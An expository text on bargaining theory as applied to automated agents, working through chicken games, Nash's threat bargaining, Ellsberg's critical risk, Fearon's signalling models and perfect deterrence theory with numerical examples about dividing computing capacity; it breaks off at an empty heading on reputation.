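# Credible threats and commitment in bargaining between automated agents

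## Threats, commitments and the game of chicken

In bargaining theory, a threat is a declared intention to harm a rival unless it does as asked, where carrying out the threat also harms the threatener. For example, a strike stops the firm's production but also costs the workers their wages. A threat is credible when the rival believes it because the threatener would in fact carry it out. Many threats are not credible because, once the rival has refused, carrying them out only adds to the threatener's losses. A commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own later choices before the rival chooses. It can make a threat credible, because an agent that can no longer back down will do what it said. It can also cause the threatened harm to occur if the rival refuses anyway or has committed itself too.

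The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out most of these ideas in the 1950s and 1960s, with wage talks, tariffs and nuclear strategy in mind. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he first thought of commitment in graduate school, while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory. He then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Schelling wrote about people, firms and governments, but the same analysis applies to automated agents, which are programs that negotiate over resources or prices on behalf of a person or firm (the agent's principal).

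### Two agents and ten units

Suppose two automated agents, A and B, must divide 10 units of computing capacity. Each can hold, which means insisting on 8 units, or yield, which means accepting whatever the other leaves, or half if neither insists. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. If the two agree, each agent's payoff is the number of units it receives. If they fail to agree, each gets the disagreement outcome, which here is a payoff of −10 because the capacity stands idle and work already promised to customers fails. The table gives A's payoff first.

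| | B yields | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A holds** | 8, 2 | −10, −10 |

In game theory, chicken is a game in which each side wants the other to yield and both suffer most if neither does. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

Schelling (1956) described the difficulty of such games in *An Essay on Bargaining*. There is a range of agreements that both sides prefer to no agreement. If both know the limits of the range, then wherever they settle, at least one of them would have accepted less, and the other knows it. A knows that B would take 2 units to avoid −10, but B knows the same about A, so the payoffs don't determine who should give way.

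The standard tool for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. If A holds, B gets 2 by yielding and −10 by holding, so B yields. If B yields, A gets 8 by holding and 5 by yielding, so A holds. "A holds, B yields" is therefore an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is "B holds, A yields". The even split is not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain 3 units by holding while the other yields.

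In another equilibrium, both agents choose at random. Let q be the probability that B holds. A's expected payoff is −10q + 8(1 − q) = 8 − 18q if it holds and 2q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 3q if it yields. A has reason to randomise only if these are equal, which gives q = 0.2. The game is symmetric, so A also holds with probability 0.2. Both agents then hold 4% of the time, both yield 64% of the time, and in the remaining 32% one gets 8 units and the other gets 2. Each agent's expected payoff is 5 − 3(0.2) = 4.4, less than the 5 it would get from an even split.

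The equilibria without randomisation require a cue that shows which agent is to hold. Two copies of one program, with no cue to tell their roles apart, can use only the random equilibrium, which has a 4% chance of disaster. Each agent would do better if it could make the other expect it to hold.

### Threats, warnings and promises

A can announce that it will hold. Whether the announcement is a threat depends on what A would want to do afterwards. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) reserves the word for an action that the speaker would plainly prefer not to take if the occasion arose. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that she will shoot is making a threat, but one who says she will call the police is only giving a warning, because she would have every reason to call them. If A has an offer of 6 units from another supplier and says that it will leave rather than accept 4, it is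 warning B. The warning can still fail, since B may doubt that the other offer exists, but A only needs to give evidence of the offer and doesn't need to bind itself to leaving.

A promise is a commitment made to the other party, who can enforce it or release the promiser from it. Schelling illustrated its value with the corporation's legal "right" to be sued, without which nobody would lend to it. Some threats also work only when combined with a promise. In one game Schelling analysed, the player Column gets 5 if left alone, and the other player, Row, threatens a response that would cut this to 1. But if Column gives in, Row's most profitable reply leaves Column with 0, so Column is better off defying the threat. To get Column to comply, Row must also promise a reply that leaves Column with 4, which reduces Row's own payoff by 1.

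The same gap can arise when A and B divide capacity. B has little reason to give up 3 units if it expects A to demand the remaining 2 later.

### Why a costly threat can be empty

Now suppose the agents move in turn, with the payoffs in the table. B chooses first, and A sees B's choice before making its own. Before B moves, A announces that it will hold if B holds.

One solves such a game by working backward from the last move. If B has held, A can hold and get −10 or yield and get 2, so A yields. If B has yielded, A can hold and get 8 or yield and get 5, so A holds. B therefore expects 8 from holding and 2 from yielding, so it holds, just as it would have without A's announcement.

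Nash equilibrium does not rule out the threat. Suppose A's strategy is to hold no matter what B does. B's best response is to yield, and neither player can then gain by changing its own strategy. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium, even though it depends on A's plan to accept −10 if B holds, which never happens. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter requirement, subgame perfection. The strategies must form an equilibrium from every point that could be treated as the start of a new game, including points the players never reach. A's plan fails this test because A would do better to yield once B has held, so only the outcome in which B takes 8 remains.

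*Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005), a lecture on international relations, describes the dynamic commitment problem, in which an actor benefits today from committing to something that it will not benefit from doing tomorrow. Its main example is NATO's policy of massive retaliation, under which the United States would answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The French doubted that the United States would accept a nuclear war for the sake of Paris, and they built their own nuclear weapons. The problem arises because, in Schelling's words, "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end," which leaves the threatener with no good reason to carry out the threat afterwards.

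Suppose A gives up the ability to yield before B moves. B now gets −10 by holding and 2 by yielding, so it yields. Losing an option has raised A's payoff from 2 to 8 units. The result is the same if the agents choose simultaneously, provided B learns of the commitment first, because removing the row of the table in which A yields leaves only one equilibrium.

The commitment has to be visible, irreversible and early. If B does not know of it, B still expects A to yield, so B holds and both get −10. If A can undo it, B can foresee that A will do so as soon as B holds. If B has already bound itself to hold, A's commitment only guarantees the crash.

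### Commitment as bargaining power

Schelling concluded from cases like this one that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." His central example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is his limit achieves nothing if the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. His limit is now real, and he only has to show the seller the bet to prove it. In practice, the seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet, one of several ways a commitment device (the arrangement that makes a commitment hold) can fail.

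Ordinary negotiators do something similar with less precision. Union leaders who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that accepting anything much below $2 would prove the leaders incompetent. Management then faces negotiators who could not accept less even if they wished to. Schelling pointed out that neither side knows quite how strong such a commitment is, and that the leaders may fix a demand management cannot meet. He also noted that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, only many ways to try, most of them ambiguous. For contrast, he imagined a society in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. There the first firm offer wins, so the outcome depends largely on who can speak first and be heard.

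An ordinary commitment fixes what an agent will do, whereas a threat, as Schelling put it, fixes how the agent will react. In chicken an ordinary commitment is enough, because holding firm is already the agent's best response to a rival that yields. Other games require a conditional commitment. In another of Schelling's examples, Column moves first and can try for a payoff of 2, which leaves Row to choose between 1 and 0 for itself. Row gains only if it commits in advance to take the 0 in that case and to cooperate if Column settles for 1.

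Other theorists had held that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the victim more than the threatener. Schelling rejected this, and the capacity-division example supports him. If the crash costs A 50 instead of 10, B still yields to a firmly bound A, because B still gets 2 from yielding and −10 from a crash. Schelling did allow that a larger loss makes the threat a worse gamble for A if B might fail to heed it through error or misunderstanding. If the chance of that is e, A expects 8 − 18e from binding itself when the crash costs it 10, and 8 − 58e when the crash costs it 50. At a 10% chance of error, A expects 6.2 in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

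### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence uses a threat to stop a rival from acting. Schelling coined "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* for using a threat to make a rival act or give something up. If A and B already have 5 units each, A's threat to wreck the arrangement if B takes any of A's share is deterrence, while a threat to wreck it unless B hands over 3 units is compellence.

Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the threatener has to take the initiative and get the timing right. A driver who has parked across a road deters others by staying there, and they must decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move must approach too fast to stop, while leaving the other driver enough time to start the engine. A demand for action therefore needs a deadline. If it is too short, the rival cannot comply, and if it is too long, the rival need not bother.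 The rival also has to know how much will satisfy the threatener, and "go back" is less clear than "stop" because it doesn't specify how far.

Both kinds of threat imply that the rival will escape punishment if it complies. A deterred rival sees this confirmed each day that it stays put and goes unpunished, but a compelled rival has to trust that no second demand will follow the first.

### What the agents do not know about each other

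So far each agent has known the other's payoffs. Under incomplete information, at least one side does not know the other's type. A type is a possible version of an agent, defined by private facts such as how much it would lose by fighting. One type of B might lose heavily in a breakdown and end with −10, while another might have spare capacity of its own and end with 3. The second type prefers a breakdown to the 2 units that a bound A would leave it, so it holds, and A gets −10.

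If A puts the probability of that second type at p, its expected payoff from binding itself is 8(1 − p) − 10p, or 8 − 18p. Yielding gives A at least 2, so A does better to yield than to bind itself when p is above one third.

B can't easily settle this by talking, since both types of B want A to believe that they have little to fear from a breakdown. Schelling thought that many such facts are impossible to convey, even when an agent badly wants to. His example is a prisoner under torture who doesn't know the secret and can't prove that he doesn't. Actions can be stronger evidence than words because the agent loses something, takes a risk or gives up options by acting. If B visibly turned down part of its usual supply and kept working, A would have evidence that B can work with less, which no message from B could provide.

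### How automated agents may differ

Schelling's essay already covers delegates whose principals give them instructions they cannot change and the other side can see. Automated agents look like an extreme case of such delegates. Four of their properties matter in bargaining: principals can bind them by instructions, rivals may be able to inspect them, anyone with the files can copy them, and they can act faster than people can intervene.

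Programs are easy to copy exactly, and two of them can exchange offers and close a deal before a person has read the first offer. How reliably a program follows instructions depends on its type. A conventional program follows its code, so a rule to refuse anything below 8 units binds it for as long as nobody can alter the code. An agent built on a language model (a neural network trained on text, which takes its instructions in ordinary language) usually follows such a rule, but is not guaranteed to.

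Inspection works best for short, simple programs, because a rival can read the code and work out what it will do. It gives much less assurance about a large neural network, whose behaviour is hard to predict from its weights. Even with a simple program, the rival needs proof that the code it read is the code that will run.

These properties may let automated agents make stronger commitments than people can, or create something like the society in which "cross my heart" is binding, but this is conjecture. The effect of speed on the risk of a crash is equally uncertain. Schelling described bargainers who commit themselves by signed letter, so each may sign while the other's letter is still in transit. Faster messages would shorten that delay, but faster agents could still commit themselves within it.

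## Calculating how far a threat would shift the terms

Before asking whether A would carry out a threat, we need to know what the threat would be worth if A did. We assume for now that each agent's plan for a breakdown is binding, so it takes effect whenever talks fail. We also assume that neither agent has promised work to customers. In a breakdown, the agents then lose only the 10 units they could have shared, so the disagreement outcome is 0 for each, instead of the −10 in the chicken game.

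### Splitting the surplus from the breakdown point

The standard calculation comes from *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), which extends the mathematician John Nash's earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. In the first stage of the model, each side commits to what it will do if talks fail. In the second, each side knows both plans and states a demand. If both demands can be met with what is available, each side gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both sides carry out their plans.

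The second stage has many equilibria. If two agents are dividing 10 units and each gets 0 if talks fail, demands of 7 and 3 are best responses to each other, and so are 4 and 6. Nash chose the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs. Nash (1950), in a RAND paper of the same title, had described two ways to derive a solution, one from axioms about the properties it should have and the other from a model of the negotiation. Later theorists still looked for a firmer reason to select this equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, worked out one that Nash had suggested but not pursued.

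The formula is simple when the total is transferable, meaning that units can pass freely between the agents and each agent values a unit equally. Let S be the total, and let dA and dB be the disagreement payoffs. If A receives x, the product of the gains is (x − dA)(S − x − dB), which is largest when

x = (S + dA − dB)/2.

Each agent gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the agents' joint gain from agreeing, S − dA − dB. If both disagreement payoffs are 0, the split is 5 to 5.

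Now suppose A can respond to a breakdown by shutting down a network link that both agents use but B needs more. The shutdown would lower A's payoff by 4 and B's by 10, leaving A at −4 and B at −10. Agreement now saves the agents 14 units of damage as well as giving them 10 units of capacity, a joint gain of 24. Each gets 12 more than its disagreement payoff, so A gets 8 and B gets 2. A has gained 3 units from the threat without shutting down the link. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions that favour extortion, draws the same parallel with trade, saying that the two sides in effect negotiate a price for not carrying out the threat.

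The teaching note *Nash Bargaining Solution* (2025) sets out a test that makes it easier to see why B concedes. The economists Ariel Rubinstein, Zvi Safra and William Thomson devised the test in 1992. It starts with a proposed split, and one agent presses for more at some risk that talks break down. The split is the Nash solution if, whenever one agent would take that risk to get more, the other would take the same risk to keep the original split rather than give in.

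An even split fails this test when only A has the weapon. If A presses for 6 units at an 8% risk of breakdown, it expects 0.92 × 6 − 0.08 × 4 = 5.2, more than the 5 it gets from an even split. If B insists on its 5 units at the same risk, it expects 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 10 = 3.8, so it would rather accept 4. At 8 to 2, A would press for a ninth unit only if the risk were below 1 in 13, but B would resist at any risk below 1 in 12, so A never has a reason to press when B would give in.

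The agents' attitudes to risk also affect the terms. In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) modelled players who each choose how tough to be, where being tougher raises the risk of breakdown. Two similar players split evenly, but a more risk-averse player gets less. The formula above assumes that both agents care only about the expected number of units, so it would overstate what a more risk-averse agent can get.

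### When a threat must hurt the rival more

In Nash's model, if carrying out a threat would lose the threatener c and the other side h, making the threat shifts the split by (h − c)/2 in the threatener's favor. The threatener gains nothing if the two losses are equal and ends up worse off if its own loss is larger. If shutting down the link would lose A 12 units and B 10, A would get only 4 units under the formula and would do better not to threaten a shutdown.

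This seems to contradict Schelling, who denied that a threat has to hurt the victim more than the threatener. The results differ because the agents commit to different things. In Schelling's cases, A commits to a demand, so A's own loss doesn't affect B's choice. In Nash's model, A commits only to what happens if bargaining breaks down. The terms remain open, so B can exploit A's greater potential loss. An agent that can commit to a demand can therefore use threats that would be useless if it could commit only to a response.

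### When both agents have the weapon

Suppose B can shut down a similar link, at a cost of 4 to itself and 10 to A. If both agents would use their weapons, each loses 14 in a breakdown. The formula gives these results:

| What follows a breakdown | A's disagreement payoff | B's disagreement payoff | Agreed split (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses its weapon | 0 | 0 | 5, 5 |
| Only A uses its weapon | −4 | −10 | 8, 2 |
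| Only B uses its weapon | −10 | −4 | 2, 8 |
| Both use their weapons | −14 | −14 | 5, 5 |

Each agent gains 3 units by planning to use its weapon, whatever the other agent plans. If B's plan is peaceful, A gets 8 instead of 5, and if B's plan is hostile, A gets 5 instead of 2. So both plan to use their weapons, and the terms are the same as if both plans were peaceful. The only difference is that a breakdown would now leave each agent 14 units worse off.

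That difference matters if talks can fail even when neither agent wants them to. If the chance of this is 5%, each agent expects 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 without the weapons and 4.75 − 0.05 × 14 = 4.05 with them. Both would gain from an enforceable agreement to give the weapons up, though neither would gain by giving up its own alone.

The example also shows how to find the best plan in larger games. Since A's share depends on dA − dB, A should choose the response that maximises this difference in breakdown payoffs, and B should choose the one that minimises it. Choosing threats is therefore a zero-sum game. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, say that a group of players has an effective threat if it can secure a positive value in a game of this kind against everyone else. One of their axioms is that all players receive the same amount when no group has an effective threat.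 In the example, A has an effective threat, worth 6, when only A is armed, and neither side has one when both are armed.

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, separate a game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. The cooperative part is the best total the agents can reach together, which they share equally. The competitive part is a zero-sum game over half the difference between their payoffs. If only A is armed, A gets 5 from the first part and 3 from the second. Kalai and Kalai also show that, for two players with full information and transferable payoffs, all the major solutions with variable threats agree, including those of Nash, John Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten. A designer who accepts the assumptions, above all that both plans are binding, therefore doesn't have to choose among these theories.

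### How much belief a fixed demand needs

Nash's calculation treats the plans as certain. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, asked how likely punishment has to seem before a threat works. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture he gave in March 1959, he described a game in which the victim can comply or resist. If the victim resists, the threatener can accept the refusal or punish it. Because punishing would also leave the threatener worse off, the threatener has to make it plausible enough for the victim to comply.

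Ellsberg's opening example was a newspaper story about a New York bank teller. An elderly woman passed him a note saying that her glass contained acid and that she would throw it at him unless he filled a bag with cash. He gave her $3,420. The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, assigns illustrative numbers to the teller's choice. The damage to him is 20 if he pays, 0 if he refuses and she does nothing, and 100 if he refuses and she throws the acid. If p is the probability that she throws it, refusing does him 100p of damage on average. He should pay whenever p is above 1/5, even if he thinks she is probably bluffing.

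Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. In the chicken game, it is the probability q of A holding firm above which B prefers to yield. Compared with yielding, B gains 3 by holding if A backs down and loses 12 if A holds too. B therefore prefers to yield when 12q > 3(1 − q), or q > 0.2. Each agent also held with probability 0.2 in the random equilibrium.

If B loses 100 instead of 10 when both agents hold, holding against a firm A leaves B 102 worse off than yielding. The critical risk falls to 3/105, or about 0.029, so B should yield even if it thinks there is a 95% chance that A is bluffing.

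A more extreme threat can be less effective, because A would also lose 100 in the crash, which gives B more reason to expect A to back down. Making the losses from the crash ten times as large reduces how strongly B must believe the threat by a factor of seven, so the harsher threat works better only if B's belief falls by less than that. Suppose B thinks there is a 25% chance that A would accept a loss of 10 and a 2.5% chance that it would accept a loss of 100. The milder threat succeeds because 25% is above the required 20%, but the harsher one fails because 2.5% is below the required 2.9%.

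How quickly a threat loses credibility as it grows depends on what the rival thinks of the threatener. French doubts about massive retaliation show how an enormous threat can lose its force. In Slantchev's account of North Korea, by contrast, the leader's cultivated image of mental instability helped make a threat against Seoul believable, even though carrying it out could mean North Korea's annihilation. A threatener can also make the threat smaller by threatening only a chance of disaster.

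### Margins for error

A threatener would be unwise to aim for a belief just above the critical risk. Ellsberg (1960) explained why in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, which applied the idea to nuclear deterrence by comparing the value to the Soviet Union of waiting with the value of striking first. He pointed out that American estimates of Soviet payoffs might be wrong, that those payoffs might change, and that Soviet behaviour might be impulsive or come from subordinates acting without authority. The larger the gap between the two values, the less likely it was that any of these would lead to a strike.

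In the chicken game, B's expected payoff from yielding exceeds its expected payoff from holding by 15q − 3. This difference is only 0.75 when q is 0.25, but 10.5 when q is 0.9. A small mistake about B's position could erase the smaller difference. If a crash would leave B at −1 instead of −10, the critical risk is 0.5, and a belief of 0.25 is far too low to make B yield. Ellsberg concluded in his blackmail lecture that such estimates are subjective and that successful blackmail is an art outside the scope of logic. The formula is therefore more useful for finding which estimates matter than for setting a threat at an exact level.

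Ellsberg also described a case from nuclear strategy in which a low critical risk is dangerous. The critical risk was the probability of an American attack at which the Soviet Union would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 100 to the Soviet Union, striking first is worth 40 and being struck first is worth 0. If q is the probability of an American attack, waiting has an expected value of 100(1 − q), so striking first is better when q exceeds 0.6. If new American weapons lower the value of being struck first to −100, the threshold drops to 0.3, and an ambiguous warning is more likely to set off a war.

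Ellsberg used this reasoning against a proposal to place unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would hardly deter one. But they would make an American first strike more damaging, which gave the Soviet Union more reason to strike first. He favoured weapons that could survive an attack without adding much to a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. A faces the same problem if B can disable A's weapon in advance, because a harsher weapon may then lead B to attack it instead of yielding.

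### Alternatives that their holder would not take

The main objection to Nash's calculation comes from models in which agents take turns making offers. In Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers game, one agent proposes a split and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer after a delay. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the units to A and B by their discount factors, δA and δB, which are both below 1. Lecture notes from MIT's *Game Theory* (2005) give the equilibrium, in which the agents agree at once and A, if it proposes first, gets a share of (1 − δB)/(1 − δAδB). If both discount factors are 0.9, A gets 5.26 units. As the factors approach 1 together, the split approaches 5 to 5. Two equally patient programs that exchange offers in milliseconds would be very close to that limit.

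Suppose A can leave the talks at any time and get 4 units from another supplier, while B would get nothing. A expects about 5 from continuing to bargain, so it would lose about 1 unit by leaving. B can therefore ignore the other supplier, and the split stays at 5 to 5. Nash's formula would give A 7 if those 4 units were treated as A's disagreement payoff. If the other supplier offers 6, A would leave for it, so B has to match the offer. A then gets 6, while the formula would give it 8.

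Under the outside-option principle, which the economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton developed in the 1980s, an alternative affects the terms only if its holder would take it, and then it only sets a minimum. Similarly, in Ray and Vohra's (2024) solution for bargaining among groups, the threat of some members to break away constrains the outcome, whereas disagreement payoffs are subtracted from what each party receives before the gains are compared.

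The principle applies to force as well as to rival suppliers. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1996) adds to Rubinstein's game an option to impose a settlement at a cost. In the capacity example, suppose A could seize 7 units, leaving B worse off than under any likely agreement. If seizing them costs A the equivalent of 3 units, the option is worth 4 and A would not use it, so in a game with full information it doesn't shift the even split. If the cost is 0.5, the option is worth 6.5, and B has to offer that much.

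A would end at −4 if it shut down the network link, compared with about 5 if it kept bargaining. If A is free to decide when the time comes, the principle implies that B will expect it to leave the link alone, so the threat gains A nothing instead of the 3 units that Nash's formula predicted.

### Which calculation to use

The choice between Nash's formula and the outside-option principle depends on what would end the talks. Nash's formula fits when something outside the agents' control could end them. If another customer might take the 10 units at any moment and leave A with the 4 from its other supplier, those 4 units are a true disagreement payoff, and A can expect about 7. The outside-option principle fits when an agent would have to choose to leave. An analyst who treats every alternative as a disagreement payoff will therefore overestimate how much bargaining power A gets from alternatives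 it would never use.

The formula can also apply when the harm continues during the talks, for example if A's program slows B's work until they agree. In that case, dA and dB are what the agents would get if the impasse never ended. Abreu and Pearce extended their analysis to repeated games in which the players can sign contracts. They note that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in these games than in Nash's original model.

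If a binding plan prevents A from sparing the link, the shutdown becomes part of the disagreement outcome, and the split moves from 5–5 to 8–2 in A's favor. The commitment is therefore worth 3 units to A in this example, and A should not pay more than that for a device that secures it.

The critical risk applies when A's demand is fixed and B can only accept or refuse it. Partial belief has a different effect in this case than in open negotiation. Suppose both agents believe that a breakdown would lead to the shutdown with probability b. In Nash's model, the expected disagreement payoffs are −4b for A and −10b for B, so A gets 5 + 3b, which is 6.5 units when b is 0.5 and 5.3 when b is 0.1. Suppose instead that A makes a single demand for 8 units, and that the agents split evenly if B refuses and the shutdown doesn't follow. B compares 2 units with 5(1 − b) − 10b and accepts only if b is above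 0.2. When b is 0.5, B accepts and A gets 8 units. When b is 0.1, B refuses, and there is a one-in-ten chance that both agents suffer the shutdown.

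## Judging whether a threat would be carried out

In his calculation, Nash assumed that each side would carry out its plan for a breakdown. A rival usually has to judge whether the other side would carry out its threat, and the facts that would settle the question, such as how much the other side would lose in a fight, are often private.

### A game of deterrence

Suppose A and B hold 5 units each. A, the challenger, can accept this division or demand 8 units. B, the defender, can then yield and keep 2 units, or fight. A's payoff from a fight is −10. B has announced that it will fight if A demands 8.

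As before, B may be one of two types. A resolved B has spare capacity and gets 3 from a fight, so it would fight. An unresolved B gets −10, so it would yield. If A assigns probability p to a fight, demanding 8 is again worth 8 − 18p to A, while leaving the division alone is worth 5. A therefore leaves the division alone if p is above 1/6.

B's announcement shouldn't change p by itself, since an unresolved B would make the same one. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is resolved, it keeps to the even division and never learns whether B was resolved. If A puts the chance at 10%, it demands 8. B yields nine times in ten, but the tenth time B is resolved and fights, which leaves A with −10 and B with 3 when both could have kept 5.

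### Why the two sides miss a better deal

The political scientist James Fearon built a theory of war on this kind of mistake. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that fighting is costly, so whatever a war decides, both sides would have done better to agree on the same result beforehand. Suppose two sides dispute $100, and each can spend $20 on a war that gives it an even chance of winning the whole amount. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides missed every deal that was better for both, not just that a state expected to gain from fighting.

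Fearon thought only two explanations for war between rational states were convincing. One is that a side can't commit to keeping a deal, and the other is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. He also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing because the sides can usually add payments or take turns.

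*Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) sets out a simple version of the private-information problem, adapted here to the 10 units. Suppose a fight gives each agent an even chance of winning all 10. Fighting costs A 1 unit, but A doesn't know whether it would cost B 1 unit or 4. A fight is then worth 4 to A, and either 4 or 1 to B. A can demand 6, which both types of B accept, or 9, which only the high-cost type accepts. If q is the probability that B's cost is high, demanding 9 gives A 9q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 5q, which is more than 6 when q is above 0.4. At q = 0.5, A expects 6.5 from demanding 9, so it is rational for A to accept a 50% chance of a fight.

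B can't prevent the fight by saying that its costs are low, since a B with high costs would say the same. Fearon proved that when an announcement costs nothing and A doesn't choose at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says.

Fearon found the same problem in the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted the warning because they knew that Russia had reason to give it whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Germany backed Austria, since revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor, and he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that this may be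 why the British foreign secretary didn't see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

Sometimes the private information is about strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance of winning. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia might have compromised if it had known this too, but it had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its own army.

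Private information makes a fight possible but not certain. Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example with the 10 units, even an observer who knew that q was 0.5 could predict only that half of A's demands would lead to fights.

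Some threats carry information even though they are only words. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* models states that know it is dangerous to change how others see their intentions. A state that threatens anyway shows that it is resolved enough to accept the danger. But the danger can also keep a resolved state quiet, and war can then occur because its rival never learned of its resolve.

### Paying for a signal and tying one's hands

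B can also try sending a costly signal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A sunk-cost signal is an expense that the sender bears whatever happens next, such as the cost of mobilising troops. Tying hands means creating a penalty that the sender will suffer only if it backs down, such as voters' anger when a leader breaks a promise to stand firm.

A sunk cost reveals B's type only if a resolved B would accept it and an unresolved B would not. No amount meets this condition in the deterrence game. If A demands 8, a resolved B fights and gets 3, so it gains 2 by keeping its 5 units in peace. An unresolved B yields and gets 2, so it gains 3 from peace. The resolved type gains less because its spare capacity makes a fight less harmful to it. It would therefore give up at most 2 to prove its type, while the unresolved type would give up as much as 3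 to pass as resolved.

Sunk costs work better when the resolved type values the units more. Suppose each unit is worth 2 to a resolved B, and a fight is worth 5. It gets 10 from the even division and 4 from yielding, so it would fight if challenged, and it gains 5 by avoiding the challenge. An unresolved B still gains only 3. Any sunk cost between 3 and 5 now separates the types, because only a resolved B would incur it.

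Tying hands works differently because it can change what B would do. Under the original payoffs, an unresolved B gets −10 by fighting and 2 by yielding. If B also incurs a penalty above 12 for yielding, it does better by fighting. Either type would then fight, so A does not need to work out B's type. If A knows about the penalty, it leaves the division as it is and B never incurs the penalty.

Tying its hands is risky for B because A may not get the message. Suppose A misses it with probability e and then demands 8, which leads to a fight. An unresolved B that ties its hands expects 5(1 − e) − 10e = 5 − 15e. If B would otherwise have yielded to a demand for 8 and received 2, tying its hands leaves it better off only if e is below 0.2. The same unwanted fight follows if A has already bound itself to demand 8.

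In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying their hands also created a greater risk of war. They never bluffed by creating either kind of cost and then failing to respond to a challenge. In the capacity example, a B that can create a penalty above 12 has little reason to choose a smaller one, because the smaller penalty might fail to deter A, and an unresolved B would then have to pay it.

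Fearon was puzzled that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real crisis. One explanation may be that real actions often combine the two kinds of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation costs money whatever happens and also raises a state's chance of winning a war. In his model, which includes both effects, bluffing is possible in equilibrium.

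A signal can also go out of date. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise has to be credible for the same reasons as a threat. They identified two difficulties. A power shift can make the gains from breaking the promise much larger than a penalty that looked sufficient earlier. A type shift occurs when the decision-makers or their aims change after the signal. Both can affect B's threat. If a fight would later leave an unresolved B at −30 instead of −10, a penalty of 13 would no longer make B fight; it would have to exceed 32. B's type could also change overnight if its program were updated.

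### Perfect deterrence theory

In *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour asked what preferences the two sides must have for deterrence to last. They allowed some defenders to prefer conflict to giving in, and objected to nuclear strategists' habit of treating every crisis as a game of chicken. If every crisis were one, no rational defender would carry out its threat, and it would be hard to explain why deterrence worked. The "perfect" in the title refers to Selten's subgame perfection.

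Their theory separates a threat's credibility from its capability. A threat is capable if carrying it out would leave the challenger worse off than the existing division does. If A got 6 from a fight instead of −10, B's threat would not be capable. A would demand 8 even if it were certain that B would fight, because 6 is better than the 5 it gets under the existing division.

In the theory, deterrence also depends on how satisfied the challenger is with the existing division. Any p above 1/18 would deter A if it already had 7 units, but p would have to be above 5/18 if A had only 3. B can therefore make a challenge less likely by giving A a larger share, which leaves B with fewer units.

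In Zagare and Kilgour's games, the challenger's threat has to be credible too. Suppose A can withdraw its demand after B refuses and return to the even division. A would rather do that than take −10, so even an unresolved B can safely refuse. The demand for 8 is serious only if A would press on, or if B thinks A might.

Zagare and Kilgour concluded that making conflict more destructive strengthens deterrence only up to a point. Past that point, further destruction adds no deterrence and may make the threat less believable, as in Ellsberg's work on extreme threats. They therefore rejected the argument that the spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful.

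### Reputation across repeated encounters

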